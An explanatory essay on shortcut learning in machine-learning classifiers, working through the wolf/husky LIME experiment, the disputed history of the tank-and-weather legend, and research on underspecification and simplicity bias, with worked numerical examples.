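# Learned features that do not match scientific knowledge, and the wolf and tank cases

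## What a learned feature is, and why test accuracy does not reveal it

A machine-learning model that sorts photographs or documents into categories can give correct answers for reasons that no expert in the subject would accept. The two standard examples are a program that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and a military program that reportedly recognised tanks by the weather. Researchers call this shortcut learning, dataset bias or spurious correlation. Engineers care about it because such a model may stop working when the background changes, for example when a wolf is photographed without snow. Philosophers of science are interested because a model that predicts well seems to have learned something about the world, and it is not obvious what.

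### Training and the held-out test

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a text or a row of measurements, and returns a label, such as "tank" or "no tank". Developers collect training data, which are examples whose correct labels they know, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure returns.

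A feature is a property of the input, or a quantity the model computes from it, that the output can depend on. Examples include the average brightness of a photograph, the outline of a gun turret, and a texture that has no name. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks also use the word for parts of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of a network's internal activity, and nodes in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), crediting Williams, attributes the resulting confusion to conflating the vehicle that carries information inside the model with the content it carries. The wolf and tank cases are about content, meaning what in the picture the answer depends on.

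Success on the training examples proves little, because a classifier could memorise them. Developers therefore keep a random part of the labelled data out of training and score the finished classifier on it. This is called the held-out test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes splitting the data this way as the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

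What the resulting score measures can be stated exactly, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, do so. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for an example and $y_i$ for its correct label, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error on $n$ held-out examples is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

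Testing is meant to estimate the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the model's average loss over the whole population that the examples came from. The error measured on held-out examples is a sound estimate if those examples played no part in making the model, are independent draws from one unchanging population, and are numerous enough. Any broader conclusion, such as that the model can recognise tanks, needs further assumptions about the task and the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that whoever draws such a conclusion must defend those assumptions.

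People may use a model under different conditions from those in which developers collected its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and a random split of the collected data into training and test sets hides it. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers shuffle data that does not come shuffled in nature. Their example is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the popular version shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

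### Three meanings of "relevant"

Someone who says that snow is relevant to a wolf classifier could mean any of three things.

Calling snow a feature can be a claim about the model, the data, or wolves. Snow is a used feature if changing only the snow in a photograph changes the model's output. It is a predictive feature if it correlates with the correct label in a given body of photographs, whether or not any model uses it. Correlation here has the broad sense that Bell and Wang give it, in which a change in one thing tends to coincide with a change in the other, for whatever reason. A feature is scientifically relevant if established knowledge of the subject ties it to the thing classified, as zoologists tie skull shape to wolves, and snow does not meet this definition.

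The puzzle arises because the three can easily differ. Skull shape, for example, predicts nothing in a set of photographs that all show the animals from behind. A feature can also predict well without causing anything. Bell and Wang give the example of tides. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other. Yet a model that forecast tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, and would continue to do so.

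Several recent works make similar but not identical distinctions. *Null importance* (2026) separates statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance, and treats a feature's importance as a family of questions with different answers. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. They found that the choice between two rival versions depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data, and they preferred a different version in each of their two real cases, credit risk and biological discovery. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes between purposes of inquiry, contrasting an auditor, who already knows what the right answer should rest on and checks the model against it, with a scientist, who hopes to learn this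 from the model.

In practice the literature mixes these meanings. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded the objections to them in each paper. In 44% the objection was that such correlations fail to carry over to new data, in 36% that they are irrelevant to the task, in 28% that they do harm, and in 18% that a human would not use them (a paper could fall into several categories). Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that statisticians would recognise. Judgements of relevance also depend on which labels are available. Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The correct label is "tench", a kind of carp. "Angler" is not among the thousand labels, so the person counts as irrelevant background.

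A shortcut is a feature that a model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but stops doing so in conditions where the task should still be solvable. Failure on photographs taken in total darkness does not show that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the task cannot be solved there. The definition does not depend on scientific knowledge, so a feature that no textbook recognises is not a shortcut if it predicts the label everywhere. Much of the disagreement about what these cases mean is about how often unrecognised features do this.

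### Two hundred photographs

In this invented example, an army has 200 photographs of woodland. A hundred contain tanks and are dark because the photographer took them all on overcast days. The other hundred contain no tanks and are all bright. The developers train a model on half of each kind and keep the other 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without for testing.

Two rules score 100% on the training photographs. The shape rule labels a picture "tank" when it contains the outline of a tank, and the brightness rule does so when the picture is dark. Both also score 100% on the held-out half. A rule with a true error rate of 3% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of classifying 100 independent test photographs without a mistake, so the developers can reasonably conclude that either rule rarely errs on photographs of this kind.

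Now a different photographer goes out. Let $q$ be the share of the new photographs that keep the old pairing, dark with a tank or bright without one. The brightness rule is right on exactly those photographs and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy is $q$. Suppose that half of the new photographs contain tanks, that the weather has nothing to do with where the tanks are, and that a fraction $d$ of the pictures are dark. Then

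$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the brightness rule scores 50% in any climate, the same as tossing a coin. If the new photographer happens to catch tanks only in sunshine and empty woods only under cloud, $q$ is 0 and the rule is wrong every time. The shape rule scores 100% throughout.

A bigger test of the same sort would not have helped. The two rules give the same answer on every photograph in the collection, so neither accuracy nor any other measure computed from their answers can separate them. Separating them requires a photograph on which they disagree, such as one of a tank in sunlight. The collection has no such photograph, so a random half of it has none either.

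Real networks behave like this too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have distinguished them by at least three features, including shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between object and position, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had been using position. People would typically have used shape, but nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended answer.

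In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this condition underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well, and partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs identical except for the random numbers that start them can produce models with different shortcuts. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares two image classifiers that both detect glasses on faces with strong accuracy but rely on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. Even 100% accuracy on a dataset would not guarantee that a trained network had learned the true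 labelling process, so the experimenters in *AttributionLab* (2023) design the network as well as the data.

### When the wrong cue predicts better

So far shape and brightness have predicted the label equally well, and a training run might have settled on shape by luck. In a changed version of the invented example, brightness agrees with the label 95% of the time, while branches and distance limit the best available shape detector to 90% accuracy. In 1,000 photographs from the old source, the brightness rule makes 50 mistakes and the shape detector makes 100. A procedure that minimises mistakes will now favour brightness, which will also score higher on the held-out test. On new photographs where weather and tanks are unrelated, again with tanks in half of them, the brightness rule's accuracy drops to 50%. The shape detector stays at 90%, provided that the new tanks are no harder to see.

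One might hope that a sensible procedure would at least combine the two cues. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 140 of the 1,000 photographs, and brightness is right on 95 of those and shape on 45. The most accurate way to combine two yes-or-no cues is therefore to follow brightness every time and ignore shape. (A shape detector that reported degrees of confidence could still tip some cases.)

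D'Amour and colleagues class this as a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification, because the model that people want cannot achieve the best held-out score. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines the same situation. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. This definition covers the 95% case but is too narrow to cover the original 200 photographs, where shape fully determines the label and brightness adds no information. The brightness rule fails just as badly in that case.

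Arjovsky and colleagues built a reproducible version of the structural case from the MNIST digits. They labelled each image by whether the digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. They coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network, given the images without colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation that varies the strength of the colour cue. As agreement between colour and label in training rises from 50% to 98%, training accuracy rises towards 99% and accuracy under the reversed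 pairing falls to 14%, while a rule that uses only shape stays near 85% on both.

Both experiments reverse the colour cue, which is a more severe change than most a model would meet in use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a case in *Why Should I Trust You?* where nobody arranged the data to mislead. They trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using an archive of internet newsgroups, and trained a second one after removing many of the words that looked unlikely to generalise. On held-out messages from the archive, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. One of the misleading words was "Posting", from the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group.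 *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post about the same research, reports that "Posting" also appeared in almost 20% of the held-out messages, and that only two of the messages containing it were about Christianity.

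## What happened in the wolf experiment and in the tank story

The wolf classifier existed, and its makers described it in print and explained that they had made it bad on purpose. The tank story is less certain. An American company did build a program to recognise tanks in the early 1960s, but nobody has produced a record of one that mistook the weather for tanks.

### A classifier built to be wrong

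Ribeiro and colleagues ran the wolf experiment to test LIME, their method for explaining single predictions, which highlights the patches of a picture that contribute most to the classifier's answer. They wanted to know whether such explanations help people notice that a classifier has learned an accidental pattern from the way the data were collected, so they needed a classifier with a known fault.

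The researchers hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed each photograph through the first part of Inception, an image-recognition network Google had already trained, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value from each small area of the picture. They then trained a logistic regression on these values, which multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

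On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues write, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". They give no accuracy for these photographs, and the figure would mean little because it would depend on how many of the wolves stood in snow.

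The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, without any explanation. The classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow behind it as a husky and a husky with snow behind it as a wolf. The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's highlighted patches and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

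Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

Before they saw the explanations, the students already had enough information to work out the classifier's rule, because snow matched its answer in all ten pictures and the animal matched it in only eight. Despite their training, fifteen students did not mention snow, and the twelve who did also speculated about other patterns.

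Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample was small. A more serious weakness is that they had no control group. The students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and some may have spotted the snow on a second look or taken the repeated question as a hint. A second group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how many did. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who mentioned snow, but it is less clear that the explanations caused the fall in trust, a net change of seven students. The students also never saw a sound classifier for comparison, so we cannot tell which of them had found the fault and which had simply become more suspicious because of the highlighted patches.

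The wolf classifier's reliance on snow was also a kind of fault that LIME can reveal, because LIME works by hiding patches of the picture and snow appears in particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a classifier that recognised "retro" photographs by their sepia tint, because the tint covers the whole picture. LIME would have the same difficulty with a tank classifier that measured overall brightness.

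### What the classifier had to work with

Zoologists distinguish wolves from dogs mainly by the skull and teeth. A wolf tends to have a longer muzzle, larger teeth and a flatter forehead than a dog of similar size, but individuals overlap, so specialists combine several measurements. Geneticists compare DNA at many places in the genome, which also lets them identify hybrids. A photograph shows no DNA and only the outer form of the head, but a good classifier could use that form. The classifier in the experiment instead relied on the ground under the animal, treating snow as a sign of a wolf. Even someone who knows no anatomy could see that this is a poor sign, because huskies are sled dogs.

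The classifier had very little information about the animals' anatomy. The lower layers of an image network typically respond to lines, curves and other simple patterns, as the essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Ribeiro and colleagues did not use the later layers, which combine these patterns into more complex features such as a muzzle. Training on only 20 photographs could also have produced many other sets of weights. The complete Inception network had already been trained to tell such animals apart, because ImageNet's thousand labels include both the timber wolf and the Eskimo dog. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a whole network would do with the same 20 pictures.

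A small attempt to repeat the wolf experiment gave a less clear result. For a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) collected 30 photographs from Google Images with the same built-in bias, trained a logistic regression on 20 of them and tested it on the other ten. The classifier worked directly on the pixels, without Inception. It got seven of the ten right, whereas a perfect snow detector would have got all ten, and tossing a coin would get at least seven about one time in six. When the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf, the explanation picked out white patches in the lower half of the picture. But van Busschbach also found the explanations volatile and heavily dependent on the method's settings. Putting snow behind every wolf in the training set allows a classifier to use snow to identify wolves, but how cleanly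 it does so depends on what other information it has.

### From experiment to accident

Within about a year, people were describing the wolf experiment as something that had gone wrong. Branwen quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network was meant to distinguish dogs from wolves but instead learned that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass. "Obviously, the network learned incorrectly," Nikolaychuk wrote. Branwen traced the story to Ribeiro and colleagues' paper and concluded that Nikolaychuk had misremembered it.

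The accidental version also appears in a report by the University of California, Irvine, where Sameer Singh, one of the three experimenters, taught. The report covers a talk he gave to a computing society in which he described the classifier. It says that one of his students had made the classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". It then describes the discovery that the classifier was only recognising snow, but does not mention that anyone had chosen the photographs to produce this result.

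The omission changes what the case is evidence for. In the published experiment, the experimenters arranged for snow to separate the training photographs perfectly, so a classifier that used snow was doing what they had set it up to do. The case would have shown the problem arising in ordinary work if a student had tried to build a good classifier and got a snow detector.

### The tank story in print

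Unlike the wolf experiment, which the 2016 paper documents, the tank story has no original report to check the retellings against. One of the oldest printed versions is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of artificial intelligence at Berkeley. In their account, the army decided in the early days of the perceptron, the first widely known kind of trainable network, to teach one to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks and the same wood with them. The network learned to separate the two sets and also succeeded on pictures kept out of training. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy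 one.

The Dreyfuses tell the story to support an argument about how much a network must share with a human brain to generalise as people do. They call it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of such networks) and cite no source. Hubert Dreyfus retold it the same year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The software developer Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), compared the two passages and found them almost identical, except that the book omits the words "the legend of". The book therefore presents the story as fact.

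Branwen has collected more than twenty tellings of the tank story. The 1972 edition of Dreyfus's book does not contain it. A similar account appears in a BBC documentary series broadcast in November 1991, which makes the date a few months earlier. Two people recalled, long afterwards, hearing the story before then. One remembers a lecturer telling it on a master's course in 1990, and the other says he heard it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

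The versions of the tank story conflict on nearly everything. The table compares the Dreyfuses' account with eight others from Branwen's collection. Those eight come from Royston Goodacre and two fellow scientists (1994), who had seen the story on the BBC programme *Horizon*; Neil Fraser, on a web page (1998); a lecturer at Rice University (2002); the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006); Gordon Rugg, in a statistics textbook (2007); Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, in a recorded interview (2011); Blay Whitby, in a beginner's guide (2012); and Tomaso Poggio of MIT, speaking to the *New York Times* (2017).

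| Version | What the program had to tell apart | What it picked up instead | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | A wood with half-hidden tanks and the same wood without | Sun with tanks, cloud without | More pictures from the same wood |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Forest with camouflaged tanks and forest without | Sun with tanks, cloud without | A new set of pictures |
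| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with tanks behind them and trees without | Cloud with tanks, sun without | A new set of photographs that the Pentagon ordered |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Crisp publicity photographs against blurred spy photographs | Unmanned tanks that fired at everything or at nothing |
| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cut-outs | A clear day against an overcast one | Pictures of both kinds in one landscape |
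| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona against the winter steppe | A demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with camouflaged tanks and forest without | Two rolls of film with different development | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | A firing range with tanks and the same range empty | Morning shadows against afternoon shadows | A correct "tank" for one that a dune hid completely |
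| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Sun against cloud | Analysts realised later |

Some of these differences are trivial, but others change the lesson. In Minsky's version the problem arose in the darkroom, not from the weather, so it could have occurred even if a careful photographer had taken every picture on the same day. In several versions the program has to tell two kinds of tank apart, which is harder than finding a tank among trees. Branwen also notes that the versions describe different errors. In some, the program fails on new pictures of the kind it had trained on, which would mean that it had merely memorised its training pictures. In others, it fails only on pictures from a new source, as it would if it had learned a shortcut.

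The story also changes over time in the collection. Every version from before 1998 that specifies the weather in each set of pictures puts the tanks in sunshine. Fraser puts them under cloud, as do several later writers. His page is also the first in the collection to give the numbers now usually included in the story, 200 photographs with half kept back for testing. A 2003 textbook on computer organisation repeats the numbers and the Pentagon's second test as the history of a real military research project, although Fraser had written that the story might be apocryphal.

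Kaufman gave several reasons for thinking that somebody made up the tank story. Even the earliest people to tell it hedged. It lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts. And many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to correct the story. Military researchers often cannot discuss their results, however, which weakens the last reason. Kaufman had also assumed that any real project must date from the decade before 1992, but he withdrew that assumption in 2017, after a reader pointed him to a paper from 1964.

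### What Fredkin remembered

The nearest thing to a witness is Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In February 2013 he emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence who had retold the tank story in 2008 while saying that he had never found its source. In the email, which Branwen reproduces, Fredkin claimed that the story came from him. He recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone presented a paper on training "a random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

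Fredkin could see from his seat that one picture was brighter than the other, which makes brightness a predictive feature of that material. But he was guessing that the network used the brightness. Someone could have tested this with a darkened copy of the picture with tanks, but Fredkin does not say that anyone did. Branwen takes his silence to mean that no proof ever emerged, since Fredkin knew the small field well and would have heard of it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, particularly if the work was secret.

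The recollection is also fifty years old, and memories that old can be unreliable. Fredkin recalled that the tank photos were sunny, as they are in the oldest printed versions, which fits his claim to be the source. But by 2013 the story had been in print for more than twenty years, and he could have picked up that detail from a printed version.

### The Philco tank recogniser

The 1964 paper that Kaufman's reader found is real, and its subject fits the tank story. Kanal and Randall worked at Philco, an electronics company in Pennsylvania. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), they applied a two-level statistical classifier to detecting complex targets in aerial photographs.

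Laveen Kanal described the project in 1991, in a foreword that Branwen quotes. The network used threshold units, which add up weighted inputs and switch on when the total passes a set value. Each unit in the first layer received input from a small, overlapping part of the image, and two further levels of units combined the outputs. Kanal's group calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of training the network step by step. On a project to recognise tanks, he wrote, the method worked so well that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports, and the group could not publish its results. The agency then funded a rival approach that used optical filters. Kanal does not mention a failure or the weather. He was recalling his own work and had no obvious reason to play down its success, so his account is good evidence that the project existed but weaker evidence of how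 well it performed.

One technical detail bears directly on the story. Before classification, Kanal and Randall put their photographs through an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form, with $I(x,y)$ for the brightness at a point, it is

$$L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4\,I(x,y).$$

Suppose a point has brightness 50 and its four neighbours each have brightness 60. The result is $240 - 200 = 40$. If the whole picture is brighter by 100, the point becomes 150, the neighbours become 160, and the result is still $640 - 600 = 40$. Any constant added to the whole picture cancels out, leaving edges and fine detail. Philco's engineers intended this effect. In a 1962 study, also quoted by Branwen, the company wrote that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale" along with broad, gradual variations that were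 of little use for finding targets.

A classifier that received only such edge pictures could not have measured average brightness in the way Fredkin suggested, but other traces of the weather can survive in them. Sunlight casts shadows with sharp edges, which the Laplacian preserves. Stronger light also increases the contrast between neighbouring points, which multiplies the Laplacian's output, whereas a uniform brightening would leave it unchanged. The Dreyfuses' version depends on shadows, so the preprocessing alone does not rule it out. Branwen also has doubts because the Philco photographs appear to have been taken from a low altitude and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting. If that is right, there was no difference in weather to learn.

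### How a question may have become a story

In Branwen's reconstruction, which combines these pieces, Fredkin heard a talk about the Philco work sometime between 1960 and 1963 and asked his question, which nobody present could answer. Someone in the audience liked the point and repeated it, but described the possible flaw as an actual one. Kanal and Randall could not correct the rumour with further publications because the Army had classified their results. The anecdote did not explain how the researchers had found the flaw, so different tellers supplied different endings. Hubert Dreyfus eventually put one version into a widely read book, and later writers copied it or changed it.

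This is an inference, and the link between Fredkin and Philco is its weakest part. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company. He remembered a random net, which in those years usually meant a network with random wiring, but Kanal's group designed its network by statistical calculation. Branwen points out that Kanal and Randall's image counts match the story, but no printed version gives counts before 1998, so people would have had to pass the numbers on by word of mouth for more than thirty years, and the match may be a coincidence.

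Philco was not the only candidate. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, released in 2005, contains the summary of a paper on a system for recognising simple and complex objects in aerial photographs, with preliminary results from a computer. In *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, Duda and Munson (1967) of the Stanford Research Institute looked at ways to remove the grey tones from aerial photographs before feeding them to a pattern recognition machine. Branwen argues that tanks were not a major concern of early neural-network research, which favours Philco, but other American groups were clearly working on related problems. The Stanford work also suggests that Philco's engineers were not the only ones who saw variations in tone as a nuisance to remove.

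The documents show that Philco built a tank recogniser and planned to remove absolute brightness from its images. Fredkin says in his email that he raised the question of brightness about a tank recogniser, and Branwen conjectures that it was the Philco machine. No known document describes a test in which any such machine failed because of the weather.

### Accidents with a witness, and the use of the two cases

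Other accidents of this kind have better sources than the tank story, which Minsky traced only to "one of our research institutions". In the same 2011 interview, he described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Looking through the scores, Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner of the page where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and confirmed that the machine had been using this difference.

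Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, reported a case of his own, which Branwen also quotes. His team was training a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich knew the tank story and was embarrassed to have repeated its mistake. Unlike the tank story, his case has a named researcher, an ordinary purpose, and an examination of what the classifier used.

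Some catalogues nonetheless treat the tank story as an event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, lists Branwen's essay in *Report 422* under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", although the essay argues that the incident probably never happened. The story can illustrate how a held-out test can mislead even if it isn't true, but it cannot count as an observed failure. The wolf experiment is a real but narrow observation. It showed that training on 20 suitably chosen photographs can produce a snow detector, and that trained students recognised the detector far more often after seeing which image patches it relied on. Neither case shows how often developers build such classifiers unintentionally, because the experimenters chose the wolf photographs to produce the fault and nobody can supply the tank photographs.

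## The view that the mismatch is a defect of data and training

Many machine-learning researchers regard a classifier that detects snow or brightness as faulty. In their view, the training examples fit several rules, the classifier learned the easiest one, and better examples or a better training procedure would have produced the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues gave the first full statement of this view in 2020. They collected failures that researchers had been treating as separate problems, including networks that failed to recognize cows away from grass and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, and argued that all were cases of shortcut learning.

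### Why training picks one rule over another

The mismatch comes partly from the data. Cows graze, so most photographs of cows show grass, and a larger collection will mostly add more cows on grass. The rest comes from the learning method, which determines which of the available cues the classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues list four influences on this: the network's architecture, the training examples, the loss function, and the optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights. Their stars-and-moons experiment illustrates the influence of architecture. The network that classified by position was fully connected, meaning that it had separate weights for every location in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut and would have learned a different rule from the same pictures.

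This supports calling the mismatch a defect, because developers choose the architecture and the examples. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's account of a similar case in rats, which seemed to tell apart colours they should barely have been able to see. The rats were smelling the paint on the maze walls, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, but if "easiest" only means whatever the network ended up learning, the claim cannot be wrong and explains nothing. It needs a measure of ease that researchers can apply before training, and several groups have since proposed such measures.

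### A worked example with two features

A very small classifier shows how training can favour one of two cues when both predict the label perfectly. Its input is two numbers for each of the army's photographs. Shape, $s$, is $+1$ if the picture contains the outline of a tank and $-1$ if it does not. Brightness, $b$, is $+3$ for a dark picture and $-3$ for a bright one. The label, $y$, is $+1$ for "tank" and $-1$ for "no tank". Both cues agree with the label in every training picture, so $s = y$ and $b = 3y$.

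Logistic regression, the method behind the wolf classifier, here computes the score $z = w_s s + w_b b$. A positive score means "tank", and the probability of a tank is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The usual loss for one picture is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, which is small when the score is large and has the correct sign. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope:

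$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = \sigma(-yz)\,ys = \sigma(-yz), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b} = \sigma(-yz)\,yb = 3\,\sigma(-yz).$$

Both weights start at zero, so the initial output is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With a step size of 0.2, the first step sets $w_s = 0.1$ and $w_b = 0.3$, a ratio of 1:3. For a tank on a dark day, shape then contributes $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ to the score and brightness contributes $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, a ratio of 1:9. The ratio grows because the larger brightness values both produce a larger weight and multiply that weight.

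A picture of a tank in sunlight has $s = +1$ and $b = -3$. The classifier's score for it is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so it gives a tank a probability of 31% and answers "no tank". Further training makes the classifier more confident in this wrong answer. Every training picture has $ys = 1$ and $yb = 3$, so every later step also moves the weights in the ratio 1:3. When the weights reach $k$ and $3k$, the score for the sunlit tank is $k - 9k = -8k$, which becomes more negative as $k$ grows.

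The weight on shape also grows less than it would have without brightness. The factor $\sigma(-yz)$, which scales every step, shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident on the training pictures. When it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the score on those pictures is about 4.6 and the weight on shape is only 0.46. Without brightness, the weight on shape would have reached 4.6 before the steps became that small.

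The number 3 is only a choice of units. If someone rescaled brightness to $\pm 1$, the two weights would be equal and the sunlit tank would score zero. The example therefore shows that scale can determine which cue the model relies on more when the data do not distinguish between them, but not that training selects a worse predictor over a better one.

A few sunlit tanks in the training set would change the outcome. If 5% of the pictures broke the pattern, brightness would still contribute 8.1 times as much as shape after the first step. But only shape would separate all the pictures by itself, and the rule that separates them by the widest margin would use shape alone. Logistic regression moves towards that rule if training continues long enough, so the influence of brightness would fade.

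Large networks trained on data with such exceptions often still keep the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give a geometric explanation in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They compare how large the weights on the intended features must be to fit only the exceptions with how large they must be to fit the whole training set. If the exceptions alone require much smaller weights, the widest-margin classifier must rely substantially on the spurious feature, because it can classify the majority with that feature and fit the exceptions with a small correction. In the two-number example, the exceptions require as large a weight on shape as the whole set does, so relying on the shortcut does not allow a smaller weight. A network with thousands of features can usually fit a handful of odd pictures with smaller weights than it would need to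 fit all the pictures.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues investigated how far this tendency goes when complex features predict as well as simple ones. They measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A feature is simple if a single cut-off separates the classes, and complex if the classes alternate in bands, since five bands, for example, need four cut-offs.

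Researchers built datasets containing both simple and complex features, trained networks on them, and then scrambled one group of features at a time by replacing its values with values from randomly chosen examples. If scrambling a feature reduces a classifier's accuracy to chance, the classifier was using that feature. In one dataset, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 249 complex ones had no effect.

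The result was the same with pictures. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle photographs.

In a further test, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples. The same networks scored 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. In the earlier example, brightness predicted better than shape, so a procedure that minimised mistakes was right to prefer it. Here, by contrast, the networks missed a rule that would have scored higher on the ordinary held-out test. This is the clearest evidence that training itself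 can be at fault, since the data contained a better rule and the networks were able to learn it.

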